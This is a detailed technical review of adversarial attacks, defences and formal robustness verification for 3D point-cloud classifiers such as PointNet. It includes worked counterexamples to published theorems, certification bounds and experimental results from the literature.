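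The paper attributes PointNet's weakness to its small critical set. This accounts well for the difference between random and chosen deletions, since a random deletion hits a critical point only about a quarter of the time, while ISO hits one every time. It explains less convincingly why some networks are more fragile than others. Every occupied cell is critical for VoxNet under the paper's definition, which by this reasoning should make it harder to attack, but its accuracy collapsed sooner than PointNet's on all three datasets. A proper test would compare versions of one network that differ in the size of their critical sets, and the paper doesn't include one.

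### The cost of working without the weights

The black-box search appears only in the KITTI results, which Wicker and Kwiatkowska give in an appendix to the longer version of the paper. The times are averages over the objects that the network classified correctly at first.

| Network | White-box ISO | Black-box ISO | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 5.06 s | 24.28 s | 3.54 s |
| VoxNet | 1.16 s | 1.44 s | 0.45 s |

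For both networks, the black-box search produced the same accuracies as the white-box search at 25, 50 and 75 percent deletion. This is expected for PointNet if deleting points one by one identifies the same critical set as inspecting the network's internals. The extra queries made the search almost five times slower, but an attacker preparing in advance can wait 24 seconds. Withholding a PointNet's weights therefore offered no protection in this test, as long as the network output its confidence.

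The VoxNet result is harder to interpret because the first theorem covers only PointNet and because the paper does not explain how ISO ranked VoxNet's cells by salience without access to the values inside the network.

### A pedestrian, two cars and real occlusions

In the paper's opening example, PointNet labelled a ModelNet40 figure of a man as a plant after ISO deleted 32 of its 2,048 points (1.6 percent). PointNet also recognised a car with 94 percent confidence, but labelled it a sofa after ISO deleted 26 points. Random deletion removed 1,905 points before the car's label changed, in that case to "sink". VoxNet recognised a car with 85 percent confidence, and changing that label took 56 deletions with ISO and 1,385 with random deletion.

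Wicker and Kwiatkowska connect the pedestrian to road safety, arguing that a vehicle that takes a person for a plant may plan badly. The example shows that PointNet's label for this shape depends on very few points, but it differs from a real road scene in two ways. The man is a drawn model with points on all sides of his body, and ISO may delete scattered points, whereas a lamp post or a parked car hides a connected patch. In a September 2019 talk, *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees*, Kwiatkowska (2019) listed the partial occlusion of contiguous points among the errors inherent in laser scans, together with very dark surfaces and misaligned sensors. ISO can find 32 scattered points whose removal changes the label even if no connected gap of that size would change it.

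This freedom is an advantage for a certificate, because proving that no set of up to r deletions changes the label also proves that no connected gap of up to r points does. A lamp post may well hide hundreds of points, though.

By the time of that talk, Kwiatkowska was presenting ISO under the heading "Can also attack 3D deep learning". Her list of automated verification methods included DLV and the two-player game for images, but not ISO. She again distinguished verification from heuristic search and said that repeating a heuristic search does not make it exhaustive. The 2023 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* also lists ISO as an attack that deletes points. ISO is the only entry in its table of popular attacks that works both with and without access to the network's internals.

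## Whether the 2019 guarantees hold

Neither theorem about ISO holds as printed. There seems to be no published check of the proofs, so the counterexamples and derivations below are original. They have not been peer reviewed, but each is small enough to verify by hand.

*Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (Tan and Kotthaus, 2021) comes closest to a published criticism, although it aimed to develop a better attack rather than to check the proofs. Tan and Kotthaus point out that several layers follow the pooling in a point cloud network, so it is hard to tell whether the points that supply the maxima contribute much to the prediction. An attack may therefore target points that hardly matter and overlook others that do.

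A misprint is unlikely to explain the problems. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's preprint and the version in the conference proceedings give the same 16-line algorithm and word both theorems and their proofs identically. In both versions, the test on line 9 accepts a deletion only if the network's confidence in the correct label does not rise. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* seems to describe the algorithm the same way, as a procedure that checks critical points one by one and leaves in place those that fail the check.

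### Changes that the head hides

The first theorem concerns the black-box version of ISO, which deletes each point in turn and counts it as critical if the output changes. One half of the proof correctly shows that every point the test flags is critical. If a deletion leaves the global feature unchanged, the head receives the same input and returns the same output.

The other half assumes that any change in the global feature reaches the output as long as no weight in the head is zero. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative values by zero, can block the change. Take the toy lamp, whose points A, B, C and D have heights 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and give it a head with one such unit:

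v = max(0, 0.6 − u), s = 0.1 − v

The network returns "lamp" if s is positive. This happens exactly when u exceeds 0.5, so the network gives every cloud the same label as the original toy network does. For the full cloud, v is 0 and s is 0.1. Deleting A lowers u from 0.9 to 0.8 but leaves v at 0 and s at 0.1. Deleting B, C or D changes nothing. The test therefore finds no critical points, although A is one. ISO then has nothing to delete, so it does not find that removing A and B together lowers s to −0.2 and changes the label from "lamp" to "table".

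Changes to different features can also cancel. If a deletion lowers two features by the same amount, a unit with weights of 1 and −1 on them receives the same input as before. The first layer of PointNet's head computes 512 values from 1,024 features, so at least a 512-dimensional space of changes to the global feature leaves all 512 values unchanged.

In a trained PointNet, the test probably finds nearly all critical points. It misses one only if the effects of deleting that point reach only inactive units or cancel exactly, or if the interface rounds the confidence too coarsely to show them. In the KITTI experiment, the black-box and white-box searches produced the same accuracies. An attack can still succeed when the test misses a few critical points, but a proof has to account for all of them.

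The white-box version avoids the problem by identifying which points supply the maxima. In a PointNet with T-Nets, these maxima must include those inside the T-Nets.

### A misclassified cloud that the search never reaches

The second theorem states that ISO finds the smallest adversarial example once it has tried every order of the critical points. Three points are enough to refute it. Let the network have two features, and let the points have the feature values

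a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0, 0).

Write l₁ and l₂ for the maxima after pooling. The head's confidence in the correct label is

s = 0.4 + 0.3 (l₁ + l₂) − 0.4 · max(0, l₁ + l₂ − 1),

and the label is correct as long as s is above 0.5. This is an ordinary fully connected head with ReLU units, so the network has the form M(L(x)) that the theorem requires.

| Points left | l₁ | l₂ | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
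| a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | correct |
| b, c | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | correct |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | correct |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | correct |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | correct |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | correct |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | wrong |

The only adversarial example is the cloud that contains c alone, so r* = 2. The critical points of the full cloud are a and b, which ISO can try in either order. Deleting either point would raise s from 0.6 to 0.7, so line 9 rejects both deletions in either order. The search therefore ends without an adversarial example, which, according to the theorem, would prove that none exists.

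The search can miss subsets of the critical points, although the proof describes it as exhaustive because it covers every order of them. Line 9 accepts a step only if it lowers the confidence or leaves it unchanged. In this case, every sequence of steps that leads to the misclassified cloud begins with one that raises the confidence, so the search never reaches that cloud.

### Why removing the test is not enough

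Without line 9, ISO solves this case. It deletes a and then b, which lowers s to 0.4. Restoring either point would raise s to 0.7, so ISO restores neither. The search still fails in other cases.

Points that tie for a maximum are not critical under the 2019 definition, so ISO does not delete them. If B in the toy lamp were as high as A, ISO would have nothing to delete, although removing both points would still change the classification to table. Choosing one critical point for each maximum, as the PointNet theorem does, solves this problem.

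Another failure arises because line 4 computes the critical set only once per pass. Take four points with three features each,

P = (2, 0, 0), Q = (1, 0, 0), V = (0, 1, 0), W = (0, 0, 1),

and let s = 1.5 + l₁ − l₂ − l₃, with the label correct if s is positive. The only adversarial example consists of V and W, with s = −0.5, so again r* = 2. The critical points of the full cloud are P, V and W. Without line 9, the first pass deletes all three, whatever the order, because Q alone is enough to keep the label correct. V and W are therefore gone before ISO considers Q. The later step that restores points does not help, because it tests them one at a time, and neither V nor W alone produces a wrong label.

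With line 9 in place, ISO finds this example. It keeps V and W because deleting either would raise s, then deletes P in one pass and Q in the next. Each version of the algorithm solves a case that the other fails to solve.

The last gap is that a "minimal" set of deletions need not be the smallest. Restoring points is meant to leave an irreducible set, in which putting back any one deleted point would make the label correct again. But a network might misclassify a shape if P is missing, or if Q and V are both missing. This happens, for instance, when each of the three points supplies its own feature with the value 1, a fourth point has only zeros, and s = 2l₁ + l₂ + l₃ − 2.5. If ISO tries deleting Q and V first, it ends with two deletions and can undo neither, although deleting P alone would have been enough.

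Other orders find P in this example, but a search that stops early may not reach them. As printed, the algorithm does not guarantee even irreducibility, because ISO tests each deleted point only once, and restoring a later point may make it possible to restore an earlier one that failed its test.

### A search that is complete

ISO's idea of concentrating on critical points can still support a complete search. After every deletion, the search must recompute the critical set, with one point supplying each maximum, and try each point in that set as the next deletion, including those whose removal raises the confidence.

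To see why this works for a PointNet without T-Nets, let D be a set of deletions that changes the label, chosen so that no smaller part of D does. Suppose the search has deleted only points of D, but not all of them. If none of the remaining points of D were critical in the current cloud, then by the PointNet theorem deleting them all would leave the global feature unchanged. The label would therefore have changed already, which contradicts the choice of D. So at least one remaining point of D is critical, and one branch of the search deletes it next. Repeating this argument shows that some branch deletes exactly D.

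If the search tries every branch of up to r deletions and finds no wrong label, the network is robust to r deletions. With 450 critical points at each step, the search must try about 202,500 sequences for two deletions and 91 million for three. It requires the network's weights because the black-box test can miss critical points.

By comparison, the exhaustive search in the second theorem is infeasible. The first critical set alone can be ordered in 450! ways, or about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A cloud of 2,048 points has only 2²⁰⁴⁸ subsets, or about 10⁶¹⁶, so checking every subset would be far faster than checking every order, though no computer could do either.

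In their conclusion, Wicker and Kwiatkowska describe ISO as a "black-box verification approach" that takes 4 seconds per input, but by their own definition a search that stops this early is heuristic. The timed runs can prove that adversarial examples exist, but not that there are none. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, emphasise more generally that "a failure to find an attack does not imply robustness".

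### Certifying a black box by trying everything

The first theorem suggested that a PointNet could be certified from its outputs alone. A verifier can do this by querying the network on every cloud the adversary could produce. This method is sound and complete, makes no assumptions about the network and needs only its labels. The numbers below are for a cloud of 2,048 points, with the time calculated at 1,000 queries per second.

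| Points deleted | Clouds to query | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 2,096,128 | 35 minutes |
| 3 | 1,429,559,296 | 17 days |
| 4 | about 731 billion | 23 years |

For an arbitrary network, a verifier that relies on queries must check every cloud to guarantee that none is misclassified, because any cloud it skips could have a wrong label.

Knowing that the network is a PointNet does not change this if it can have at least as many features as there are points. Such a network can reserve one feature for each point, with the value 1 for that point and 0 for all others. The global feature then records exactly which points remain. For any subset T, one ReLU unit in the head can compute

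max(0, points of T present − other points present − |T| + 1),

which is 1 if exactly the points of T remain and 0 for every other subset. The head can use this unit to misclassify T and nothing else. Even the scores for all other clouds give no hint of it, because the unit's value there is zero.

Three deletions are therefore about the practical limit for a single object, and certifying a whole test set for three deletions would take years on the same machine. Going beyond these limits requires a verifier that uses information about the network's internals.

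### A certificate from ranked feature values

Using the weights of a PointNet without T-Nets makes certification much faster. The method uses the fact that deleting r points always leaves at least one of the r + 1 points with the highest values of a feature.

Run the per-point network h on the whole cloud once, and rank the values of each feature k from largest to smallest:

hₖ[1] ≥ hₖ[2] ≥ … ≥ hₖ[n].

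Now let an adversary delete any r points, or fewer, with r smaller than n. At least one of the top r + 1 points for feature k remains, so the maximum is still at least hₖ[r+1]. Deleting points cannot raise a maximum, so it is at most hₖ[1]. Every cloud x′ that the adversary can produce therefore satisfies

hₖ[r+1] ≤ uₖ(x′) ≤ hₖ[1] for every feature k.

These ranges enclose every possible global feature without listing a single subset. The verifier then carries them through the head by interval arithmetic. For a unit with weights wₖ and bias b, the smallest possible value combines the lower end of each feature that has a positive weight with the upper end of each feature that has a negative weight:

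lowest value = b + Σ (positive wₖ) · hₖ[r+1] + Σ (negative wₖ) · hₖ[1].

The highest value of a weighted sum comes from taking the upper end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) describes the same rule for graph networks, splitting each weight matrix into its positive and negative parts. A ReLU unit replaces any negative end of its range with zero, and the verifier repeats the procedure for the next layer. In the last layer, it bounds the difference between the original label's score and each competitor's. If every difference has a lower bound above zero, no deletion of up to r points can change the label.

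The calculation takes one pass through h, a ranking for each feature and roughly two passes through the head. The ranges only widen as r grows, so a verifier can reuse the ranking and test increasing values of r until the proof fails.

The two-feature lamp from the ISO run illustrates how the certificate works. Its first feature is the height of a point, with ranked values 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Its second is the first coordinate, with ranked values 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. The score for "lamp" is s = u₁ − 0.5 + 0.1 · u₂.

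| Deletions allowed | Range of u₁ | Range of u₂ | Lower bound on s | True minimum of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The lower bound is positive for one deletion, so r* > 1. Since ISO changed the classification from lamp to table with two deletions, r* = 2.

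### Why the certificate can fail on a robust network

The bound of 0.30 for one deletion is slightly too low because it combines u₁ = 0.8, which requires deleting A, with u₂ = 0, which requires deleting C. An adversary with one deletion cannot delete both. The ranges are correct for each feature separately, but together they allow combinations that no single cloud produces.

An error this small can change the outcome. If the constant in the score is 0.82 instead of 0.5, deleting A leaves s = 0.01, deleting C leaves 0.08, and deleting B or D leaves 0.11, so the network withstands any single deletion. But the certificate's lower bound is 0.8 − 0.82 + 0 = −0.02, so the verifier cannot certify this. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. With only one feature, this particular error would not arise, because deleting the r highest points reaches the lower end of the range exactly.

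Interval arithmetic in the head also loses precision, as the three-point network on which ISO failed shows. That network also withstands any single deletion, with s never below 0.6. For r = 1, l₁ and l₂ each range from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic lets their sum range from 0 to 2. It takes the sum to be 0 in the term that raises s and 2 in the term that lowers it, which gives a bound of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The sum cannot be 0 and 2 at once, and even l₁ = l₂ = 0 would give s = 0.4.

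Bounds that track linear relations between values, such as those of Lorenz and colleagues, lose less precision inside the head. On this network, ISO would wrongly report that no deletions change the label, while the interval certificate is inconclusive.

No published measurement seems to show how many deletions the certificate would cover on a trained PointNet. In ISO's examples, 32 deletions changed the classification of a man to a plant and 26 changed that of a car to a sofa, so a sound method cannot certify that many deletions for those inputs. The certificate may well cover far fewer. With 1,024 features and some 450 critical points, each critical point supplies the maximum for slightly more than two features on average. Ten typical deletions would thus lower perhaps two or three dozen features, but the certificate allows for all 1,024 falling to their eleventh-highest values at once.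 However, neighbouring points on a smooth surface often have similar features, so the eleventh-highest value may be close to the highest, which would help the certificate cover more deletions.

The threat model covers only the deletion of points. An added point could raise any feature above hₖ[1], so the upper bound would no longer hold. For a network with T-Nets, a verifier could first bound the matrices in the same way and then compute a range for each feature of each point. The pooled maximum would lie between the (r+1)-th largest lower end and the largest upper end. These bounds are still sound, but the ranges widen at each stage.

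### From no verdict to an exact answer

When the certificate is inconclusive, the verifier can split the problem into cases. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) does this for graph networks, which classify data made of nodes and connecting edges. The adversary may delete or insert a limited number of edges. A fast test shows that an adversarial example exists, shows that none exists, or is inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, the algorithm picks an undecided edge and examines both the case where the adversary alters it, which leaves one fewer change available, and the case where the adversary does not.

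The same procedure works for points, with the ranked-value certificate as the fast test. For the lamp with the constant 0.82, the verifier could split on A:

- If the adversary deletes A, it has no deletions left. The remaining points B, C and D give s = 0.01.
- If A stays, u₁ is exactly 0.9. One deletion among the other points can lower u₂ to 0 at most, so s is at least 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08.

Both values are positive, so a single split proves what the certificate alone could not. The method is complete with enough splits, because a cloud with no undecided points has an exact label. However, the number of cases can double with every split. Lu and colleagues show that the corresponding problem for graph networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

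Liu and colleagues instead use a constraint solver to get exact answers for graph networks. They assign a yes-or-no variable to each edge that the adversary may change, limit the number of changes and use the solver to check whether any permitted choice lets another class score at least as high as the original. If the solver proves that none does, the network is robust. They present their tool, GNNev, as the first exact verifier for graph networks that combine neighbouring nodes by taking a maximum. They also note that solver-based methods of this type have an advantage over the search by Lu and colleagues because they can produce a record of the proof for others to check.

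A PointNet without T-Nets fits this form closely. Each point can be a node with an edge to a single central node, which takes the maximum over its neighbours, so deleting a point amounts to deleting its edge. But PointNet's size makes it difficult to verify this way. Lu and colleagues write that verification of graph networks is limited to very small ones, such as those with three layers. PointNet has five layers before the maximum and three after it, and the central node would have up to 2,048 edges.

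## 2018 to 2021: attacks that show misclassified inputs exist

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers found misclassified variants for most of the shapes they tried. Most of their attacks are white-box and use the gradient to find which small change to each point's coordinates most lowers the network's score for the correct label. The attacker moves the points slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, usually for no more than a few hundred steps. Each success gives an upper bound on r*, the size of the smallest adversarial change, for that input and network.

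### Moving and adding points

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, attacked PointNet by choosing a wrong label t in advance and minimising

f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′).

Here D is the size of the change, and f is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds t's score, or zero once t scores highest. The weight λ balances the two terms. The attack tries ten values of λ and keeps the smallest change that succeeds.

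The test used 250 ModelNet40 shapes of 1,024 points, scaled to fit a ball of radius 1, with nine wrong labels as targets for each shape. When the attack could move all points, it succeeded in all 2,250 cases, with an average l2 distance of 0.30. If every point moved equally, each would move less than 0.01. A sound l2 certificate for these shapes therefore cannot exceed 0.30 on average. The true limit is lower because an adversary who accepts any wrong label can choose whichever of the nine requires the smallest change.

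*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) limited the l∞ distance instead. It used projected gradient descent, which moves any coordinate that has changed by more than ε back to the limit after each gradient step. With coordinates between −1 and 1, ε = 0.01 cut PointNet's accuracy from 88.3 to 7.1 percent, so r* ≤ 0.01 for about nine in ten of the shapes it had classified correctly. At ε = 0.075, its accuracy was zero.

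To add points, Xiang and colleagues placed copies on top of critical points and used the gradient to move them away. This attack also succeeded every time, with an average of 51 or 88 added points, depending on how they measured the distance from the original shape. They did not count copies that had moved by less than 0.01, although these were still in the cloud when the network misclassified it. The counts are therefore not strict upper bounds on r*.

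Their attack with compact clusters gives a clearer bound because each cluster has 32 points. One cluster produced the chosen label in 78.8 percent of cases, and three clusters did so in 99.3 percent. When the added points had to form miniature aeroplanes, one aeroplane succeeded in 54.6 percent of cases and three in 97.3 percent. The paper's summary claims a success rate above 99 percent for all its targeted attacks, which is too high for some of them.

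The misclassified clouds rarely fooled other networks. Those with moved points fooled a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, only 5.5 percent of the time, and PointNet++, a successor that applies PointNet to nested neighbourhoods, only 3.9 percent. Xiang and colleagues suggested that special properties of 3D networks might explain this and make a defence possible.

Results from a slightly different attack soon weakened that explanation. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) also found poor transfer at first, with PointNet++ correctly classifying 94.2 percent of the clouds made to fool PointNet. That figure fell to 5.5 percent when they added momentum, which accumulates the gradient over successive steps. An attacker without access to a network can therefore train a substitute, attack it, and try the results on the real target.

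### Deleting points

Deletion has no gradient, because a point is either present or absent. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, replaced it with a movement towards the centre of the cloud, where a point contributes little to the shape. In a check with 100 of 1,024 points, deleting them and moving them to the centre gave the same label more than 95 percent of the time. The score of point i is

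sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ²,

where L is the network's classification loss and rᵢ is the point's distance from the centre. A high score means that moving the point inwards raises the loss. The attack deletes a few of the highest-scoring points, computes new scores for the rest, and continues.

Deleting 200 points this way reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for random deletion. Therefore, r* is at most 200 deletions for about half of the shapes that PointNet had classified correctly. The best strategy that Zheng and colleagues could build from critical points alone reduced accuracy only to 58.1 percent. Testing only that strategy would overestimate PointNet's accuracy under the worst-case deletion of 200 points by at least 13.8 percentage points.

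Zhang, Yang and colleagues estimated the importance of a critical point from the features it supplies. For each feature, they multiplied the drop from the highest value to the second-highest by the feature's effect on the correct class's score. Their attack lowered accuracy from 89.2 to 78.9 percent by deleting 40 points and to 67.6 percent by deleting 200. When r = 1, the ranked-value certificate uses the same second-highest values, but as a bound rather than an estimate.

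### Rotating the whole shape

*On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-box attack that only rotates the point cloud. The attack divides the possible angles about the three axes into 64 regions and keeps a running estimate of how often rotations from each region fool the network. It uses Thompson sampling to favour the promising regions while still trying others. It needs only the predicted label to tell whether an attempt has worked.

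When any angle was allowed, ten attempts per shape fooled PointNet 98.3 percent of the time and the three other networks at least 95.7 percent of the time. These networks had seen rotations about only one axis in training, so they had little reason to recognise an overturned chair. The results for small angles are a better test of robustness. With 100 attempts per shape, PointNet's results were:

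| Largest angle about each axis | Success with rotation alone | Success with the white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| 11.25 degrees | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| 5.63 degrees | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| 2.81 degrees | 5.5% | 95.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 95 percent "within an imperceptible rotation range" of ±2.81 degrees. The white-box attack achieved this rate by starting from a rotation in this range and then changing the rotation matrix by gradient descent. The resulting matrix can stretch or compress the shape, and the algorithm does not keep its rotation within the original range. On average, the distortion at this setting could change squared distances by up to 29 percent, enough to lengthen a shape by 13 percent in some direction or shorten it by 16 percent. For rotation alone, the experiment establishes r* ≤ 2.81 degrees per axis for only 5.5 percent of the shapes and leaves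 the others undecided.

### How few points are enough

Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, tried to change as few points as possible. Their attack gives each point a variable aᵢ, which is 1 if the point may move and 0 if it may not. Minimising the number of points that may move is NP-hard in general, so they let each aᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 and minimised the sum. Gradient descent can be applied to this version, but it does not guarantee the smallest set of points.

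On ModelNet40, the attack fooled PointNet 89.4 percent of the time by moving an average of 36 of 1,024 points, and 89.0 percent of the time by adding an average of 38. Results were similar on the scanned objects of ScanObjectNN, where moving 34 points succeeded 91.7 percent of the time. Of the five networks tested, DGCNN, which links each point to its neighbours in feature space, was the hardest to fool on ModelNet40. The attack succeeded against it 62.2 percent of the time and needed 107 points on average.

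About half of the points that the attack selected on PointNet were critical. On ScanObjectNN, starting the search from critical points reduced the average number of points from 37 to 29, while the success rate fell only from 90.2 to 88.0 percent, so the "minimal" examples were probably often larger than necessary. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) gives a stronger bound for its own PointNet. That network's accuracy on ModelNet40 was zero when an attacker could modify 30 points, so r* ≤ 30 for every test shape it had classified correctly.

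The following upper bounds all come from attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40 shapes. The networks were trained separately, and the success rates were measured on different sets of shapes.

| Permitted change | Attack | Access | Upper bound on r* | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving all points, l2 distance | Xiang and colleagues | White-box | 0.30 on average | 100% |
| Moving all points, l∞ distance | Sun and colleagues | White-box | 0.01 | about 92% |
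| Modifying points | Kim and colleagues | White-box | 36 points on average | 89.4% |
| Adding points | Kim and colleagues | White-box | 38 points on average | 89.0% |
| Deleting points | Zheng and colleagues | White-box | 200 points | about 50% |
| Rotating about three axes | Zhao and colleagues | Black-box | 11.25 degrees per axis | 69.5% |

### Defences and adaptive attacks

Many early attacks left stray points floating off the surface, so an obvious defence was to remove them. *DUP-Net* (2018) describes the best-known version, which deletes points whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually large, then uses a second network to refill the cloud before classification. The paper argues that a second attack is difficult because the deletion step has no gradient.

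An attacker can avoid this filter by leaving no stray points. Liu, Yu and Su did this in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (2019) by deforming the object's surface, using white-box access to the classifier. One of their attacks grows thin sticks out of the object, another pulls whole regions towards a few "sink" points, and a third pushes the surface outwards and spreads the points evenly over it again. Against PointNet with outlier removal, these attacks succeeded 82 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 47 to 57 percent for attacks that shifted points slightly. The changes are large and visible, so the bounds on r* are weak. When Kim and colleagues reimplemented the attacks, the stick attack changed 210 points on average and the sink attack moved all 1,024.

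An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of how a defence works to target the defence and the network together. Removing A and B from the toy lamp leaves a table with only two points, C = (0.3, 0, 0.3) and D = (−0.3, 0, 0.1). Suppose a defence deletes every point more than 0.65 from its nearest neighbour. An attacker who adds a point at (0, 0, 0.9) fails, because its nearest neighbour, C, is 0.67 away and the defence deletes it. An attacker who knows the rule adds (0.3, 0, 0.6) instead. This point is only 0.3 from C, so it stays, and the network returns "lamp".

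Sun and colleagues applied the same idea to DUP-Net. At each step, their attack checks which points the filter would delete, treats that choice as fixed, and computes the gradient for the remaining points. An attack aimed at the undefended classifier had left DUP-Net with 84.5 percent accuracy, but the adaptive attack reduced it to zero. The average l2 distance rose from 0.77 to 1.62, so the defence did force the attacker to make larger changes to the input. It gave almost no protection against projected gradient descent, which left 5.4 percent accuracy at ε = 0.01 even without adapting to the filter. Liu, Jia and Gong report that Ma and colleagues had also broken DUP-Net in 2020, with an attack based on joint gradients.

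GvG-PointNet++, a defence from 2020, predicts the object's centre from each local region of the point cloud and ignores regions whose prediction is too far off. The attack in its original evaluation targeted only the final classification, and the discarded regions blocked the gradient. Sun and colleagues tried two attacks to get around this. The first keeps the predicted centres accurate while changing the classification, so that the altered regions stay in use. The second makes the centre predictions inaccurate until the network has discarded too much of the object to recognise it. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was 5.4 percent under the original type of attack, 2.2 percent under the first new attack and zero under the second.

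A failed adaptive attack does not prove robustness either. Zhang, Yang and colleagues built a detector that slightly alters each cloud many times and flags it if the network's outputs vary too much. They then attacked the network using gradients averaged over 100 such alterations. The detector generally did as well as before or better, which they took as evidence of its robustness. But the attack only tried to lower the correct class's score, and a stronger one would also directly try to reduce the variation that the detector measures.

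Adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered clouds correctly, held up better. At ε = 0.05, a PointNet trained this way kept 16.1 percent accuracy under a 200-step attack, compared with 1.3 percent for an ordinary PointNet. It was less accurate on unaltered shapes, at 80.5 percent compared with 88.3 percent. Sun and colleagues traced part of the remaining weakness to PointNet's maximum operation, and a learned replacement that sorts the feature values raised the best accuracy under attack to 47.0 percent. A stronger attack could still lower the 16.1 and 47.0 percent figures, and only a proof can guarantee a minimum accuracy.

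Researchers disagreed about whether such proofs were worth pursuing. Sun and colleagues considered the lower bounds from certified methods unhelpful in practice and preferred adversarial training. Liu, Jia and Gong considered certified defences urgent because a series of other defences had been broken. The record up to 2021 supports Liu, Jia and Gong's view where an adversary can choose the attack, although a certificate too small to cover realistic changes would be of little use.

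### Newer networks

The attacks above targeted networks published between 2016 and 2020. More recent networks still misclassify many altered shapes, even when no adversary chooses the alterations. *ModelNet40-E* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2025) simulated the errors of a laser scanner, which grow with distance and at oblique angles, and replaced some points with random ones. At the heaviest setting, which replaces 4 to 8 percent of the points, accuracy fell from 89.5 to 43.8 percent for Point Transformer v3, a network from 2024, and from 88.9 to 33.8 percent for PointNet.

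Each newly misclassified cloud is an adversarial example under any threat model that permits that much noise, so an adversary under the same limit could cause at least as many misclassifications. The benchmark includes no attacks, so it does not show how small a change an adversary would need.

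## 2021: proofs for rotated and distorted point clouds

Attacks had shown that small rotations can fool PointNet. In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues presented 3DCertify at the computer vision conference ICCV. They describe it as the first verifier for point cloud networks. For a given shape, it can prove that no rotation within a stated range changes the label. It also handles shearing, twisting, tapering, combinations of these, and small independent movements of all the points. It needs the network's weights, and its certificates are deterministic and apply to the original network.

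Like other incomplete verifiers, 3DCertify works in three stages. It computes bounds on every coordinate that hold for all permitted rotations, carries them through the network, and checks that the correct class always has the highest score. If the check fails, a misclassified rotation may or may not exist.

The classification experiments use PointNet without T-Nets. In 2021, verifiers of this type could not efficiently bound a T-Net, although later ones can.

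### Two straight lines around a curve

When a point (x, y, z) rotates about the vertical axis by an angle θ, its first coordinate becomes x cos θ − y sin θ, which traces a curve as θ varies. 3DCertify encloses this curve between two straight lines, a lower and an upper bound, in what is called a linear relaxation. A weighted sum of linear functions is also linear, so the verifier can carry these bounds through much of the network without error.

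The lines come from a first-order Taylor approximation. Let f(θ) be one coordinate of the rotated point, and let t be the middle of the range of angles. Then

f(θ) = f(t) + (θ − t) · f′(t) + R(θ), with R(θ) = ½ (θ − t)² · f″(ξ)

for some ξ between t and θ. The first two terms describe the tangent at t, and R is the error of the tangent. The exact value of ξ is unknown, but it must lie within the range of angles. 3DCertify therefore puts the whole range in place of both ξ and θ and uses interval arithmetic to find a lowest value L and a highest value U for R. The lower line is the tangent shifted by L, and the upper line is the tangent shifted by U.

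The same formula works for any transformation with continuous second derivatives. With several parameters, the tangent has one slope per parameter, and the error term includes the second derivatives for every pair of parameters. The formula also covers combinations such as a twist followed by a rotation, because chaining two functions with continuous second derivatives gives another.

Lorenz and colleagues work through the point (1, 1, 1) for all angles between −90 and 90 degrees, or −π/2 and π/2 in radians. The middle of the range is t = 0, and the first coordinate is

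cos θ − sin θ = 1 − θ + R(θ), with R(θ) = ½ θ² · (sin ξ − cos ξ).

Over this range, sin ξ lies between −1 and 1 and cos ξ between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their difference between −2 and 1. The factor ½ θ² lies between 0 and π²/8. Multiplying the two ranges gives

−π²/4 ≤ R(θ) ≤ π²/8, or roughly −2.47 to 1.23.

The second coordinate has the same error bounds around its own tangent, 1 + θ, and the third does not change.

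These bounds are correct but very loose. The true error of the first coordinate is cos θ − sin θ − 1 + θ, which is zero at θ = 0, falls to −π/2 (about −1.57) at −90 degrees and is never positive. The tangent alone is therefore a valid upper bound, but the calculation raises it by 1.23.

Part of the slack comes from interval arithmetic treating sin ξ and cos ξ as independent. The value −2 combines a sine of −1, which requires ξ = −90 degrees, with a cosine of 1, which requires ξ = 0. The rest comes from pairing the worst ξ with the largest θ². At a range this wide, the lines don't help. They are 3.70 apart, whereas applying interval arithmetic directly to cos θ − sin θ gives constant bounds of −1 and 2, which are 3 apart.

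### Splitting the range of angles

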